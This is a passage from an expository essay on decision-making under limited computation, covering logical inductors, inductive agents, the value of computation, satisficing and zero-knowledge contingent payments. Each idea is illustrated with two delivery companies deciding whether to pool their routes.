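Ian Hacking proposed one in the same year, and Pettigrew develops it further in *Logical ignorance and logical learning* (2020). Under the Dutch book argument, bets are irrational if they lose in every possible world, so the result depends on which worlds count. Hacking counted the *personally possible* ones, those the agent has not yet ruled out by observation, reasoning or any other means. A planner who hasn't computed the digit has not ruled out the worlds in which it is a 7, and the ticket pays in those, so the loss is not certain for the planner. Computing the digit removes worlds from the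 set, just as looking at a coin does. Pettigrew's example is a student who fills in a truth table to find out whether a formula is always true. The student can reasonably be unsure at first and grow more confident with each of the four rows.

Some logical ignorance is still open to criticism. Pettigrew uses Good's 1967 theorem that an agent never expects to do worse by getting free information before it chooses. Suppose the digit in the bet came early enough for the agent to compute. Without computing it, the agent takes the 0.6. If it computes the digit first, it expects an even chance of earning 1 or 0.6, which averages 0.8. The computation is therefore worth up to 0.2, and an agent that could do it with resources worth less than that but doesn't is open to criticism. Pettigrew concludes that an ideal agent, whose computing uses no resources, must still be logically omniscient.

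Hacking's approach places few limits on what an agent may believe. An agent breaks no rule if it is 99 per cent sure, for no reason, that a remote digit is a 9, or if it is a company that is sure its software will find a plan worth 110.

### Prices for unproved statements

Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a stricter standard that treats probabilities as prices. A share in a statement pays a dollar if the statement is true, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30 per cent. Each day, a slow process of deduction adds newly proved statements to a list. Traders see the history of prices and buy or sell shares, using any strategy that can be computed in time polynomial in the number of days so far.

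A trader *exploits* the market if it can gain without limit while its possible losses stay limited. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, a trader buys one share a day, and the proof appears on day 10. The trader never risks more than 5 dollars, and after the proof it gains 50 cents a day forever. A *logical inductor* is a series of prices that no such trader can exploit. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an algorithm can compute one. Each day, the algorithm combines the strategies of more and more traders and looks for prices at which the combined trader would neither buy nor sell.

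As $n$ grows, the price of "the $n$th digit of pi is a 7" approaches 10 cents, provided that no efficient method can select digits that are 7s more or less than a tenth of the time. If the price stayed at 15 cents, a trader could keep selling shares at a profit. Prices can also reflect a pattern long before the proofs are available. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy came to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved results after verifying enough of the earlier ones.

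They describe their algorithm as impractical, partly because it wastes computing power and may take extremely long to reach good prices. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory gives no usable estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a particular task. Company A could not use the theory to work out whether a weekend is enough.

A negotiator also has to act, whereas a logical inductor only forms beliefs. A market can test a new trader at little risk by letting it trade with a tiny stake. Caspar Oesterheld explains in an interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk, that this doesn't work for decisions. For example, someone who ignores advice to exercise more will never learn whether it was good.

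### Recommendations and promises

Oesterheld and colleagues therefore wrote a theory of decisions rather than beliefs. An agent faces an endless series of decision problems. In round $t$ it sees a finite list of options, chooses one and receives a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. It doesn't find out what reward the other options would have given, and the theory doesn't assume that they would have given any particular reward. The options can differ completely from one round to the next. The agent tries to maximise its reward in the current round and ignores the effect of its choice on later rounds.

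Each time it chooses, the agent states an estimate $\alpha_t^e$ of the reward it will get. It draws on a set of *hypotheses*, such as all programs that run within a certain time. In each round, a hypothesis outputs a *recommendation*, one of the options, and a *promise* $h_t^e$, the reward it predicts if the agent follows the recommendation. In a chess game, a hypothesis might recommend a knight move and promise 0.6 of a point.

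The theory places two requirements on the agent. The first is that it must not overestimate its rewards in the long run. Its average overestimation after $T$ rounds is

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\alpha_t^e-r_t\right),$$

and for any positive margin, however small, this average must eventually stay below it.

The second requirement, *coverage*, is about hypotheses that promise more than the agent's own estimate. The agent *rejects* a hypothesis in every round in which this happens. It may do so a finite number of times without giving a reason, but to go on forever it needs evidence from tests, which are rounds in which it chose what the hypothesis recommended. If $M$ is the set of test rounds, the record of the hypothesis after $T$ rounds is

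$$\sum_{t\in M,\;t\le T}\left(r_t-h_t^e\right).$$

If the agent rejects a hypothesis infinitely often, the hypothesis's record in those rounds must fall towards minus infinity. Oesterheld and colleagues call an agent that meets both requirements a *boundedly rational inductive agent*, or inductive agent for short.

Each requirement is weak on its own. An agent can avoid overestimating by always estimating 0, however badly it chooses, and it can avoid having to reject anything by always estimating 1, because no promise can be higher. Together, the requirements force the agent to estimate at least as much as any promise that keeps coming true, and to earn at least what it estimates.

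The promises are useful because an agent that simply followed the hypothesis with the best average results could be misled. Suppose A compared two planning programs by their averages and happened to run the better one mostly in hard weeks. The worse program would then have the higher average. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that any deterministic schedule of tests can be biased like this on some series of problems. A program that makes promises can promise less in a hard week, and A can then judge it by whether it delivered what it promised.

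### An auction in which hypotheses spend credit

To show that a computer can meet both requirements, Oesterheld and colleagues construct an agent that holds an auction in every round. Each hypothesis has a balance of virtual money and bids the reward it promises, or its whole balance if that is less. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and adopts the bid as its own estimate. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward.

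Suppose the delivery companies decide every week whether to pool, and pooling earns 110 and 60 in alternate weeks, an average of 85. (Dividing everything by 120 would put the rewards between 0 and 1.) Three hypotheses compete, each with a starting credit of 200. The first two recommend pooling, but the first promises 120, the value of the best plan, and the second promises 84. The third recommends separate routes and promises 70, which is what separate routes earn.

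| Week | Winning bid | Earned | Credit left behind the promise of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 110 | 190 |
| 2 | 120 | 60 | 130 |
| 3 | 120 | 110 | 120 |
| 4 | 120 | 60 | 60 |
| 5 | 84 | 110 | 60 |

By week 5 the hypothesis that promises 120 can bid only 60, so the one that promises 84 outbids it. From then on, the winning hypothesis gains 26 in each good week and loses 24 in each bad one, so its credit slowly grows.

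The companies pool in all five weeks, but their estimate of the total changes. This affects the terms of the deal, because an even split of the surplus gives B 55 if the total is 120 and 37.5 if it is 85. If pooling had earned only 65 on average, both hypotheses that recommend it would have run out of credit, and the companies would have gone back to separate routes.

A good hypothesis could lose all its credit through early bad luck, so the agent also gives every hypothesis an allowance. Each hypothesis's allowance must add up to infinity over time, while the average amount the agent hands out per round must shrink to zero. Both conditions hold if hypothesis $i$ receives $1/(n\,i^2)$ in round $n$. In the example, if the promise of 120 received an allowance of $10/n$ in week $n$, it would have enough credit to win again around week 50. After another bad week, it would have to wait until about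 week 550.

This agent meets the requirements because of how its accounts work. Whenever a winner gets less than it bid, the difference comes out of its credit, and no balance can fall below zero. Total overestimation therefore can't exceed the total credit the agent has handed out. With the schedule above and no starting credit, that is at most 12.3 after 1,000 rounds, or about 0.012 per round. The agent meets the coverage requirement because a hypothesis that promises more than the winning bid must have too little credit to back its promise. If this keeps happening while the hypothesis's total allowance grows without limit, it must have lost that credit in tests.

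The auction takes little computing beyond running the hypotheses, since it only has to find the highest bid, whereas a logical inductor has to search for a set of prices. But an inductive agent always needs slightly more computing power than the hypotheses it judges. Otherwise a hypothesis could simulate the agent, recommend an option the agent won't choose, and promise the maximum reward of 1. The agent would keep rejecting that hypothesis without ever testing it.

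### Safe options and pseudo-random lotteries

Suppose some option always pays at least $L_t$, and both the option and the amount are easy to compute. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that an inductive agent's average reward is then at least the average of $L_t$ in the long run. If a hypothesis recommends this option and promises $L_t$, the reward is always at least the promised amount, so the agent can reject the hypothesis only finitely often. The delivery companies have such an option in keeping separate routes, so in the long run they will average at least 70 a week, however many bad proposals they receive.

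The result on lotteries covers payoffs that are fully determined but the agent can't predict. A series of payoffs is pseudo-random with mean $\mu$ if no method within the agent's computing limits can select in advance an infinite set of rounds in which the payoffs average anything other than $\mu$. If one of the options has pseudo-random payoffs and their mean is easy to compute, an inductive agent earns at least $\mu$ per round in the long run.

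The proof uses a hypothesis that recommends the lottery and promises $\mu-\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small margin. The agent has only limited computing power for deciding when to test this hypothesis, so the payoffs in the test rounds average $\mu$. The hypothesis's record therefore rises by about $\varepsilon$ per test, and the agent can reject it only finitely often. After the last rejection, the agent's estimate is never below $\mu-\varepsilon$, and its rewards have to keep up with its estimate.

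This gives the intuitive answer to the bet on pi. If pi's binary digits are pseudo-random, as they appear to be, an agent that keeps facing such bets learns to bet on the digit when the certain payment is below 0.5 and to take the payment when it is above 0.5, so it takes a payment of 0.6.

Company A can likewise value its software's output at 85, even if the output is fully determined, as long as it lacks the computing power to tell good weeks from bad ones in advance. In the table above it can tell them apart, because good and bad weeks alternate. A hypothesis that used this pattern could recommend pooling in odd weeks with a promise of 110, and separate routes in even weeks with a promise of 70. Following it would earn 90 on average, and an inductive agent whose set of hypotheses included it would learn to earn at least that much.

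### Games against agents that predict each other

Bargainers try to predict each other, and prediction causes a second problem for logical omniscience. Suppose an agent can take 0.5 for certain or open a box that contains 1 if the agent's program takes the 0.5, and nothing otherwise. If an omniscient agent knows it will take the 0.5, it also knows the box contains 1, so it should open the box instead. If it knows it will open the box, it also knows the box is empty, so it should take the 0.5. No agent can therefore know the value of both options and choose the better one. An inductive agent avoids the contradiction because it learns only from the rewards it receives. It gets nothing whenever it opens the box, so it learns to take the 0.5 in nearly every round.

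Most work on learning in games instead aims to minimise *regret*, the amount by which the best available adviser would have done better than the agent. On AXRP, Oesterheld gives an example in which this goes wrong. Someone who can predict the agent fills two boxes with money. Each box gets a million dollars for every percentage point of probability that the agent will choose the left one, and the right box gets one extra dollar. An agent that always chooses the left box earns 100 million dollars a round but has a regret of one dollar, because the right box held more. An agent that minimises regret learns to choose the right box and earns only one dollar a round.

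Two inductive agents that play the same game repeatedly can settle into many different patterns of play. A player's *security level* is the most it can guarantee itself with one fixed action, whatever the other player does. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any pattern of joint play that gives both players more than their security levels, some pair of inductive agents will settle into that pattern or one arbitrarily close to it. Conversely, no inductive agent earns less than its security level on average in the long run, provided it considers at least the simplest hypotheses. Game theorists call such results *folk theorems*.

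In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose each player gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 1 and leaves the other with 0. The security level is 0.2, so lasting cooperation is possible even though both agents care only about the current round. In the proof, both agents estimate, say, 0.5 and cooperate in nearly all rounds. If a hypothesis recommends defecting and predicts a payoff of 1, the agents have to test it because its prediction is higher than their estimate. They do this in rare rounds when the other player also defects. Each test yields 0.2 instead of 1, so the hypothesis's record keeps falling and the agents can go on rejecting it.

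In this proof the two agents coordinate their tests so that defection always fails. So the theorem shows that agents can cooperate while meeting this standard of rationality, but not that agents built by different people will. Oesterheld says on AXRP that exact copies would learn to cooperate, because neither can defect without the other doing the same. In Oesterheld's experiments, which used fairly simple hypotheses, the agents generally learned to defect.

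The theorem doesn't determine how the delivery companies divide the money. Suppose they bargain every week over a total of 85. If their demands add up to more than 85, they work separately, and A earns 40 and B earns 30. Any division that gives A more than 40 and B more than 30 could become permanent.

### Slow learning, costly tests and single offers

Because the guarantees concern averages over infinitely many rounds, an agent could choose badly a million times and still satisfy them. Oesterheld and colleagues accept this. They write that no theory could say how best to use, for example, ten hours on a particular computer to solve any given problem, so they require only that the agent learn. On AXRP, Oesterheld explains that the speed of learning depends on how soon the agent gives credit to a good hypothesis and how much it gives to bad ones. An agent that gives a lot of credit early finds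 the good hypothesis sooner but spends more time following bad ones. The companies in the example needed only four weeks, but they had just three hypotheses.

Testing can also be expensive. Suppose a vendor's planning program promises 120 every week but produces plans worth 50. Each test earns the companies 35 less than A's software would, and they have to keep testing the program for as long as it promises 120. Under the theory, the tests become so rare that their average cost falls to zero.

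That is little help if a single test could bankrupt the company. The theory does not model bankruptcy, because another round always follows and the agent ignores how today's choice affects later ones. Oesterheld suggests on AXRP that the auction could also pay winners for future rewards, with later rewards counting for less, but he had not analysed this version in detail. One difficulty is that a hypothesis with a good plan for the next 100 rounds might lose the auction in round 50 to one that ruins the plan.

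The companies can often test delivery plans more cheaply by running the vendor's program on last month's orders. Plans are easy to check, so the companies can calculate what these would have earned without sending out a truck. They can't do this with promises that depend on how customers or partners will react.

Some proposals, such as a merger, come only once and have no track record of their own. A merger can still be one round in a long series of decisions, because the rounds don't have to resemble each other. A hypothesis may have built up credit in earlier rounds with a rule such as "joint ventures earn two thirds of what their promoters predict", and the agent can use it to estimate what the merger is worth. But no single round affects a long-run average, so the theory allows the agent to accept or refuse the merger whatever the estimate is. To judge a single offer, the agent also has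 to assume that its past decisions are a reasonable guide to this one.

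## Whether to accept a proposal one cannot yet solve

An agent that receives an unsolved proposal can accept it on a guess, refuse it, or first use computing time to find out more. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Halpern, 2008) reduces this choice to a one-player game taken from Halpern's joint work with Rafael Pass. The player sees a long number and may guess whether it is prime. A right guess wins $10, a wrong guess loses $10, and saying nothing wins $1.

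Standard game theory assumes that thinking takes no effort, so the only equilibrium in this game is to give the right answer. Halpern expects most people to pass if the number is long. A primality test runs in polynomial time, but buying a larger computer or writing the program may cost more than the prize.

Suppose the player believes one of the two answers with probability $p$. Guessing it is worth

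$$10p-10(1-p)=20p-10,$$

which is more than 1 only if $p$ is above 0.55. A player who finds both answers equally likely should therefore pass, while one who is 60 per cent sure should guess, for an expected 2 dollars.

If the player can compute the answer first at a cost of $c$, that option is worth $10-c$. It beats the alternatives if

$$c<10-\max(1,\;20p-10).$$

A player with no idea of the answer should pay up to 9 dollars for the computation. One who is 90 per cent sure can expect 8 dollars from guessing, and so should pay at most 2. If the computation is right only nine times out of ten, a player with no idea of the answer should still pay up to 7 dollars for it.

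In *Algorithmic Rationality*, Halpern and Pass (2014) use harsher stakes: a right guess wins 2 dollars, a wrong one loses 1,000, and passing still pays 1. The player now has to be more than 99.9 per cent sure before guessing. Halpern and Pass again expect people to pass when the number is long. But the number in this version is a random odd one, and only about $2.9/n$ of odd numbers with $n$ binary digits are prime. A player who always answers "composite" loses about 0.9 dollars on average at 1,000 digits, but above roughly 2,900 digits that answer beats passing and requires no computation. A player who considered only computing and passing would miss that option.

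In a negotiation, an agent can pass by keeping the fallback, guess by signing, or compute by running the software before answering. It might sign if the best solution is valuable enough, if the solution it expects to find is valuable enough, only once it has a solution, or whenever it can withdraw later.

### Accepting on theoretical value

The case for accepting on theoretical value has three premises:

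1. The best joint delivery plan earns 120, and the companies earn 70 separately.
2. An agreement allows the companies to run any joint plan.
3. A rational agent takes the option with the best outcome available to it.

The first two are true. The third is plausible only if "available" means the agent can bring the outcome about. Philosophers discuss this restriction under the slogan "ought implies can", which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* describes as a bridge between what agents can do and what they should do. Company A is allowed to run the best plan, but it can't count on finding it by Monday.

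Acting on this argument can leave A worse off than working alone. Suppose A promises B 55, which is B's fallback plus half of the theoretical surplus. Pooling adds only 15 on average, but B gains 25, so A averages 30, which is 10 less than it earns alone.

The forecast should include any improvement expected in A's software, and when it is expected. A defender could argue that such improvement will make the attainable value approach 120 in a long partnership, and that may be true. If A expected to find the best plan every week from the second year on, the attainable value over ten years would average 116.5 a week.

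A low theoretical value is a much better reason to refuse, since no method can earn more than the best plan. Suppose pooling required a shared booking system that cost 5 a week, and a relaxation showed that no joint plan could earn more than 74. The companies could then reject the proposal without running any planning software.

### Accepting on attainable value

An agent that decides by attainable value compares what it can expect to get from each option. Splitting the attainable surplus of 15 evenly gives A 47.5 and B 37.5. If B receives a fixed 37.5, A keeps 72.5 when the plan earns 110 and 22.5 when it earns 60.

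One objection is that the odds may be wrong, since they come from past runs that may not resemble this week's deliveries. A can check how wrong they would have to be. If the good plan turns up with probability $q$, A does better by pooling when

$$110q+60(1-q)-37.5>40,$$

that is, when $q$ is above 0.35. So A doesn't have to believe the figure of 50 per cent exactly. It only has to be confident that the true figure is not as low as 35.

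Another objection is that an average ignores risk. Suppose A is a small company to which each doubling of its income matters equally. An even chance of 72.5 or 22.5 is then worth the same to A as a certain 40.4, barely more than its fallback. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon describes giving students and friends a problem in which the payoff depended heavily on an uncertain event. When they couldn't compute the odds, they disliked an option that could bring a very large profit or ruin, and they tried to invent alternatives that depended less on the event. Negotiators can often do the same by changing the terms.

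If B has the better heuristic and would average 105 on the same deliveries, B should do the planning, which raises the surplus from 15 to 35.

### Accepting only with a solution in hand

A cautious agent might refuse to sign until someone has found a plan. Plans are easy to check, so having one removes the uncertainty about what the deal will earn. If A searches first and finds the plan worth 110, the companies can split a surplus of 40, which gives A 60 and B 50. If A finds only the plan worth 60, they keep their separate routes. On average, A earns 50 and B earns 40, and neither company ever earns less than it would alone.

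Somebody has to search before the two companies have agreed to anything. A expects to gain 10 from a search, so it won't pay 12 for one by itself, even though the two companies together would expect to gain 20 from it. A also needs B's order book to plan joint routes, and B may not want to show it to a competitor without a contract.

Many ordinary agreements would never happen if people insisted on a solution first. In the Nobel lecture *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) gives the example of an employer who hires a secretary without knowing which letters the secretary will have to type. This suits both sides if the employer can't yet tell which tasks will be useful and the employee doesn't much mind which of them to do. The delivery companies could similarly agree that B's trucks will follow any legal plan A produces, within fixed limits on hours and distance,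 so that the plan can be chosen when A knows more.

Having a solution is sometimes not enough, because a party may also need to understand the principles behind it. In an online discussion of bargaining, one commenter recalled being offered a coordination scheme and mishandling it, and the deal fell through because the commenter understood the scheme's principles just too late. This is weak evidence, since the commenter gave no details, but such a failure is plausible because a party to a coordination scheme has to apply it in situations that nobody has written down, where a list of instructions is little help.

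Drivers can follow a route plan without understanding how A's software found it. But if two trucks break down, B would have to rely on A to repair the plan. An agent can reasonably insist on understanding a solution it will have to adapt alone, but insisting every time would rule out most dealings with experts.

### Accepting with a right to withdraw

Someone in the same online discussion mentioned a familiar sales trick, in which the offer gets worse if the customer goes home to think about it. To get the better offer, the customer has to decide before doing the computation. A right to withdraw afterwards removes that pressure.

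With such a right, the companies sign on Friday, look at A's plan on Monday and go back to separate routes if it earns less than 70. Pooling is then worth

$$\tfrac12\cdot110+\tfrac12\cdot70=90,$$

so the expected surplus rises from 15 to 20. How the companies share it depends on the payment to B:

| Terms | A, good plan | A, bad plan | A's average | B's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B gets 55, no withdrawal | 55 | 5 | 30 | 55 |
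| B gets 37.5, no withdrawal | 72.5 | 22.5 | 47.5 | 37.5 |
| B gets 37.5, withdrawal allowed | 72.5 | 40 | 56.25 | 33.75 |
| B gets 50, withdrawal allowed | 60 | 40 | 50 | 40 |
| B gets 55, withdrawal allowed | 55 | 40 | 47.5 | 42.5 |

The payment of 55, which was a mistake for A without the right to withdraw, becomes acceptable with it. But if the companies add this right and leave the payment at 37.5, B is worse off than before because it loses its payment in the bad weeks. B should agree to the right only in return for a higher payment. A payment of 50 gives each company a gain of 10.

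A right to withdraw later is attractive because the agent can accept a proposal without forecasting whether it will find a good plan. Accepting can't leave the agent worse off than refusing if withdrawing is free and fully restores the fallback, and if the agent can judge the plan before the right expires. Judging the plan in time is easy for delivery routes and hard for something like a merger.

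Withdrawing is rarely free, though. In a bad week, withdrawing saves the companies 10, the difference between 70 and 60. If they have already told drivers and customers about the new routes, and changing back would cost more than 10, they should run the bad plan.

A right to withdraw can also reopen the bargaining. Once A has the plan worth 110, it can threaten to leave unless B accepts 31. The companies can prevent this by tying the right to something they can check: either may leave only if the best plan on Monday morning earns less than 70. (A could still hide a good plan, which belongs with the strategic problems of the next section.)

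When several parties are free to leave an agreement, each one's right to leave is a risk to the others. Halpern describes a group at a bargaining table in which everyone gets 2 if all stay. If anyone leaves, those who leave get 1 and those who stay get 0. No group of any size can gain by leaving together, but a single departure hurts everyone who stays. If there are $n$ parties and each of the others stays independently with probability $s$, staying has an expected value of $2s^{n-1}$. Staying is then better than leaving only if $s$ is above 50 per cent with two parties, 93 per cent with ten and 99.3 per cent with a hundred. If B gives up a depot when it signs, it is in the position of someone who stays at the table, and A's freedom to leave may harm B more than B's own freedom to leave helps it.

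Accepting on attainable value is the most general of the four rules, provided the agent calculates that value for the exact terms on offer and allows for risk. Pooling is worth 85 to the two companies if they must run whatever A finds, 90 if they may withdraw for free, and 110 if they already have the good plan. The other rules are useful when an agent has too little data to estimate the odds.

### What one more step of computation is worth

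An agent with time left before the deadline must also decide whether to keep computing. In the late 1980s Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed treating computations as actions with benefits and drawbacks. *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives their definition of the *value of computation* as the expected improvement in the agent's decision if it performs the computation and then continues in the best way, minus the utility lost to all that computing. When no computation has a positive value, the agent should stop and act.

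This is hard to calculate because it covers everything the agent might compute later. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, also study a simpler rule that assumes at most one more step. If $\mu_i$ is the agent's current estimate for option $i$ and $\mu_i'$ is its estimate after the step, then the step is worth

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i \mu_i'\big]-\max_i \mu_i-c.$$

A step that can't change the agent's choice is worth nothing and still costs $c$.

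Suppose that on Saturday night A's software has found only a plan worth 50. The forecast for Monday is then about 68, less than the 70 from separate routes, so it may seem sensible to switch the computers off. But one such run in six reaches 110, and if the companies can still withdraw on Monday, letting the software run gives them

$$\tfrac16\cdot110+\tfrac56\cdot70\approx76.7.$$

Sunday's computing is therefore worth up to 6.7, or about 6,700 euros, even though the plan will probably be useless.

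The one-step rule tends to stop too early, because changing a decision can take several steps. In the prime-guessing game with stakes of 10 dollars, suppose a player with no idea of the answer can buy independent hints, each of which is right 54 per cent of the time. One hint leaves the player 54 per cent sure, just below the threshold of 55 per cent, so it is worth nothing by itself. Two hints agree about half the time, and then the player is 58 per cent sure and should guess, so the pair is worth about 30 cents. A player who looked only one step ahead would never buy the first hint. Hay and colleagues prove that the one-step rule never leads an agent to compute when the best possible rule would have it stop.

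They also prove that an agent should expect to take no more steps of thinking than the value of knowing the answer for certain divided by the cost of a step. In the prime game, a player with no idea of the answer would gain 9 dollars from knowing it. If each step costs 50 cents, the player should expect to take at most 18 steps.

That limit applies to the average. In a particular case, the evidence may keep cancelling out. Because money already spent doesn't count against the next step, the agent can be right to continue at every step and still spend more in total than the decision was worth.

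For some decisions, there is also a firm limit on how many simulated trials are worth running. Suppose an agent can take a guaranteed payoff of 0.5 or rely on a new program that yields 1 when it succeeds, and the agent considers every success rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. If each simulated trial of the program reduces the agent's payoff by 0.001, an agent following the best policy never runs more than 247 trials.

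Finding the best sequence of computations is itself usually intractable. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) adds that for an agent that already reasons well, perfect control of its own reasoning can be worse than none, because the agent reaches the same answer after more computation. Modest control, such as the one-step rule, can do better than either extreme.

### Deciding how long to decide

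If deciding whether to compute also takes computing power, an agent seems to need a further decision about whether to make that one. Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, illustrates the regress with a choice between a certain 100 dollars and a payment of 0 dollars if a given 500-digit number is prime and 200 if it isn't. The agent can read the terms but doesn't know what they imply, so its options include computing the answer, perhaps on a calculator. But it may not know whether the calculator can handle 500 digits, so its options also include ways of choosing a method, such as buying a book of algorithms. It may be unsure which book to buy, and so on.

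Lipman proves that the list of options stops growing if the theorist extends it far enough, possibly beyond every finite level. Every way of thinking further is then already on the list, and the agent takes whichever option looks best to it. The agent doesn't have to work through the levels, which are only the theorist's way of describing its situation. Savage had asked whether a theory that allowed for the effort of thinking would lead to paradox, and Lipman's result shows that it need not.

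The proof doesn't help an agent choose, and the description may not fit real agents. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, objects that the effort needed to solve each further level rises quickly while the benefit soon shrinks, so a problem with infinitely many levels has little relevance to the one a limited agent faces.

Other writers stop the regress earlier. Halpern and Pass count the computation used to run a program against a player, but not the computation used to choose it, because they assume that experienced players already know how the programs behave. Russell (2017), in *Defining Intelligence*, notes that a finite machine can run only finitely many programs, so at least one does best in a given range of situations, and a designer should aim for that one. The machine then doesn't have to work out how long to think, though the designer still does. Lin, in *On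 the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, tries to explain why it is rational to stop at some finite level, as people do every day. Lin proposes that an agent may act once further thought about how to decide is no longer clearly better than acting.

Simon proposed *satisficing*, in which an agent sets an aspiration level, looks at options one at a time and takes the first that meets it, instead of searching for the best. Simon points out that the agent then doesn't need to estimate how much effort it would take to get more information. In two chess positions, Simon looked for a move, rather than the best move, that led to a clearly won position. This reduced the lines of play to consider from about $10^{24}$ to fewer than 100.

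Selling a house shows how satisficing reduces calculation. Suppose one offer arrives each day, equally likely to be anywhere from 10,000 to 20,000 dollars, and the owner must sell by the third day. The last offer will average 15,000, so on the second day the owner should accept anything above that. This policy yields an average of 16,250 from the last two days, so that is the best minimum for the first day. Simon shows that the best minimum is always what the seller can expect by waiting, but calculating it requires the odds of every later offer. A satisficing seller instead starts with a high price and adjusts it in response to the offers.

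Simon extends the rule to groups by calling an outcome satisfactory if every member gets at least some minimum. Any joint plan worth more than 70 can satisfy both delivery companies, given a suitable payment. If A found a plan worth 80 on Saturday, the companies could stop searching and divide the value, with 35 going to B and 45 to A.

Satisficing can lead to poor choices. In Thorstad's example, someone wants a hotel room for under 150 dollars, within five miles of a conference, with three stars and breakfast. They turn down an excellent room for 100 dollars because it is six miles away, and book a barely satisfactory one at the top of the price range. Similarly, companies that stopped at a plan worth 80 would miss one worth 110, the value that such runs always reached by Monday in A's records.

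Thorstad also denies that satisficing ends the regress, because the agent still has to choose the aspiration level, the order of search and a way of adjusting both. That seems logically right, but in practice the adjustment can take little computation, because aspirations rise when good options are easy to find and fall when they aren't. Simon suggests that in the long run this might lead to the same choices as working out exactly how much search is worthwhile. A company has time to learn this way if it plans every week, but not if it is considering its only merger.

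Thorstad proposes judging the thinking and the action separately. A's planners may have been right to stop computing on Saturday, given what continuing would have cost, and still have signed a bad agreement based on what they had found.

### Terms that divide the risk

The companies can also change how much each of them loses if the search goes badly. Instead of a fixed 37.5, B could take about 44 per cent of earnings, which averages the same amount. B then gets 48.5 in a good week and 26.5 in a bad one, while A gets 61.5 in a good week and 33.5 in a bad one, up from 22.5 under the fixed payment. If each doubling of income matters equally to A, the deal is now worth as much to A as a guaranteed 45.4, up from 40.4. If the same is true of B, the deal's value to B falls from 37.5 to 35.8. The companies can agree on a slightly higher share for B that leaves both better off than the fixed payment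 did.

A share also limits the damage from a wrong estimate. Suppose the companies mistakenly bargain over the theoretical value of 120 and give B 55/120 of whatever they earn. A then averages 46 and B averages 39, so both still gain. The same mistake with a fixed payment left A with 30.

However, a share weakens A's reason to keep searching. If another day of computing would add 10 to the plan's value and cost 7, it is worth doing, but A would receive only 5.6 of the 10. The companies can fix this by sharing the computing costs in the same proportion as the earnings.

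If an outsider does the planning, the companies can pay only on delivery. They might offer a reward for any legal plan worth at least 110 and check the plan before using it. Suppose a planner has an even chance of finding such a plan and the search costs 5. The planner will try if the reward is above 10, and the companies gain if it is below 40, which is the plan's surplus. The planner bears the risk of failure, and the companies don't need to know how the planner's software works or how often it succeeds.

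But a planner who shows the plan first may never be paid, and companies that pay first may receive a worthless plan. In *Zero-Knowledge Contingent Payments Revisited* (2017), Campanelli, Gennaro and colleagues call this the classical problem of fair exchange, which the two sides cannot solve without a trusted third party. A public payment network such as Bitcoin can serve as that third party.

Bitcoin Core (2016) announced the first sale of this kind on the network. Gregory Maxwell, in California, bought the solution to a $16\times16$ Sudoku puzzle for 0.10 bitcoin from Sean Bowe, who was at a conference in Barbados. The method relies on a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. It also uses a *hash*, a short fingerprint that is easy to compute from a key but practically impossible to turn back into the key. The sale has four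 steps:

1. The buyer writes a program that checks solutions. The buyer doesn't need to know how to find one.
2. The seller encrypts the solution and sends it with the hash of the key, along with a zero-knowledge proof that the encrypted solution passes the check and that the hash belongs to the right key.
3. The buyer makes a payment that the seller can collect only by publishing the key.
4. The seller collects the money, which reveals the key. If the seller doesn't do so within a set time, such as a day, the buyer can take the money back.

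The proof took about 20 seconds to produce on a laptop and a few milliseconds to check. A program can check a delivery plan too, so in principle the companies could buy one in the same way. They would get a solution for one week but not the method for finding it, so they would have to pay again the following week.

Campanelli and colleagues found a flaw in the Sudoku scheme. The scheme let the buyer generate the proof system's initial parameters, so a dishonest buyer could choose ones that made the seller's proof leak information. The researchers wrote a program that used this flaw to learn the contents of a Sudoku cell without paying. The seller can prevent this by running extra checks on the parameters, or the two sides can generate them together.

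Even a sound proof reveals that a solution exists. This hardly matters for a Sudoku, which people expect to have a solution, but it can matter a great deal in a negotiation. Once a planner proves it holds a plan worth 110, the companies know that pooling is worthwhile, and they may look for such a plan themselves. Campanelli and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a software company would pay just to learn that its new program has a bug, because it could then delay the release.

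They designed a different exchange for such cases. The seller proves only that the seller knows the key if the claim is true, and almost certainly doesn't if it is false. The proof is valid either way, so the buyer can't tell from it whether the claim is true. The buyer finds out when the seller publishes the key to collect the payment.

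## Bargaining when each side must choose what to compute

In the previous section, only A chose how long to compute, and B's fallback stayed at 30. But B has computers too, so what each company should compute over the weekend depends on what it expects the other to do. Larson and Sandholm modeled this problem in 2000, with each company's strategy covering both what it computes and what it offers.

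### Three problems and one weekend

The companies face three hard problems: A's own routes, B's own routes and the joint routes. The weekend has $T$ equal steps, and in each step, each company runs its software on one of the three problems. Neither company can see what the other is working on or has found, and they don't communicate until the deadline. On Monday morning, one company makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the other accepts, both run the proposer's joint plan, the receiver gets the amount offered, and the proposer keeps the rest. If the other refuses, each company runs the best routes it has found for itself.

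The fallbacks therefore depend on what the companies compute. A earns 40 alone if its computers spend the weekend on its own routes, and, say, 36 if it has to reuse last week's. B earns 30 alone with a weekend's work on its own routes and 22 without it. Time spent on the joint plan increases the amount to divide but leaves a company worse off if the talks fail.

Computation has three uses in this model. It improves a plan, as in the earlier sections. It also helps a company predict what further computation will achieve, because each result moves the company to a new node of its performance profile tree. Finally, it can give a company information about its opponent. If A runs its software on B's deliveries for an hour and gets poor routes, B probably has poor routes too and may accept a low offer.

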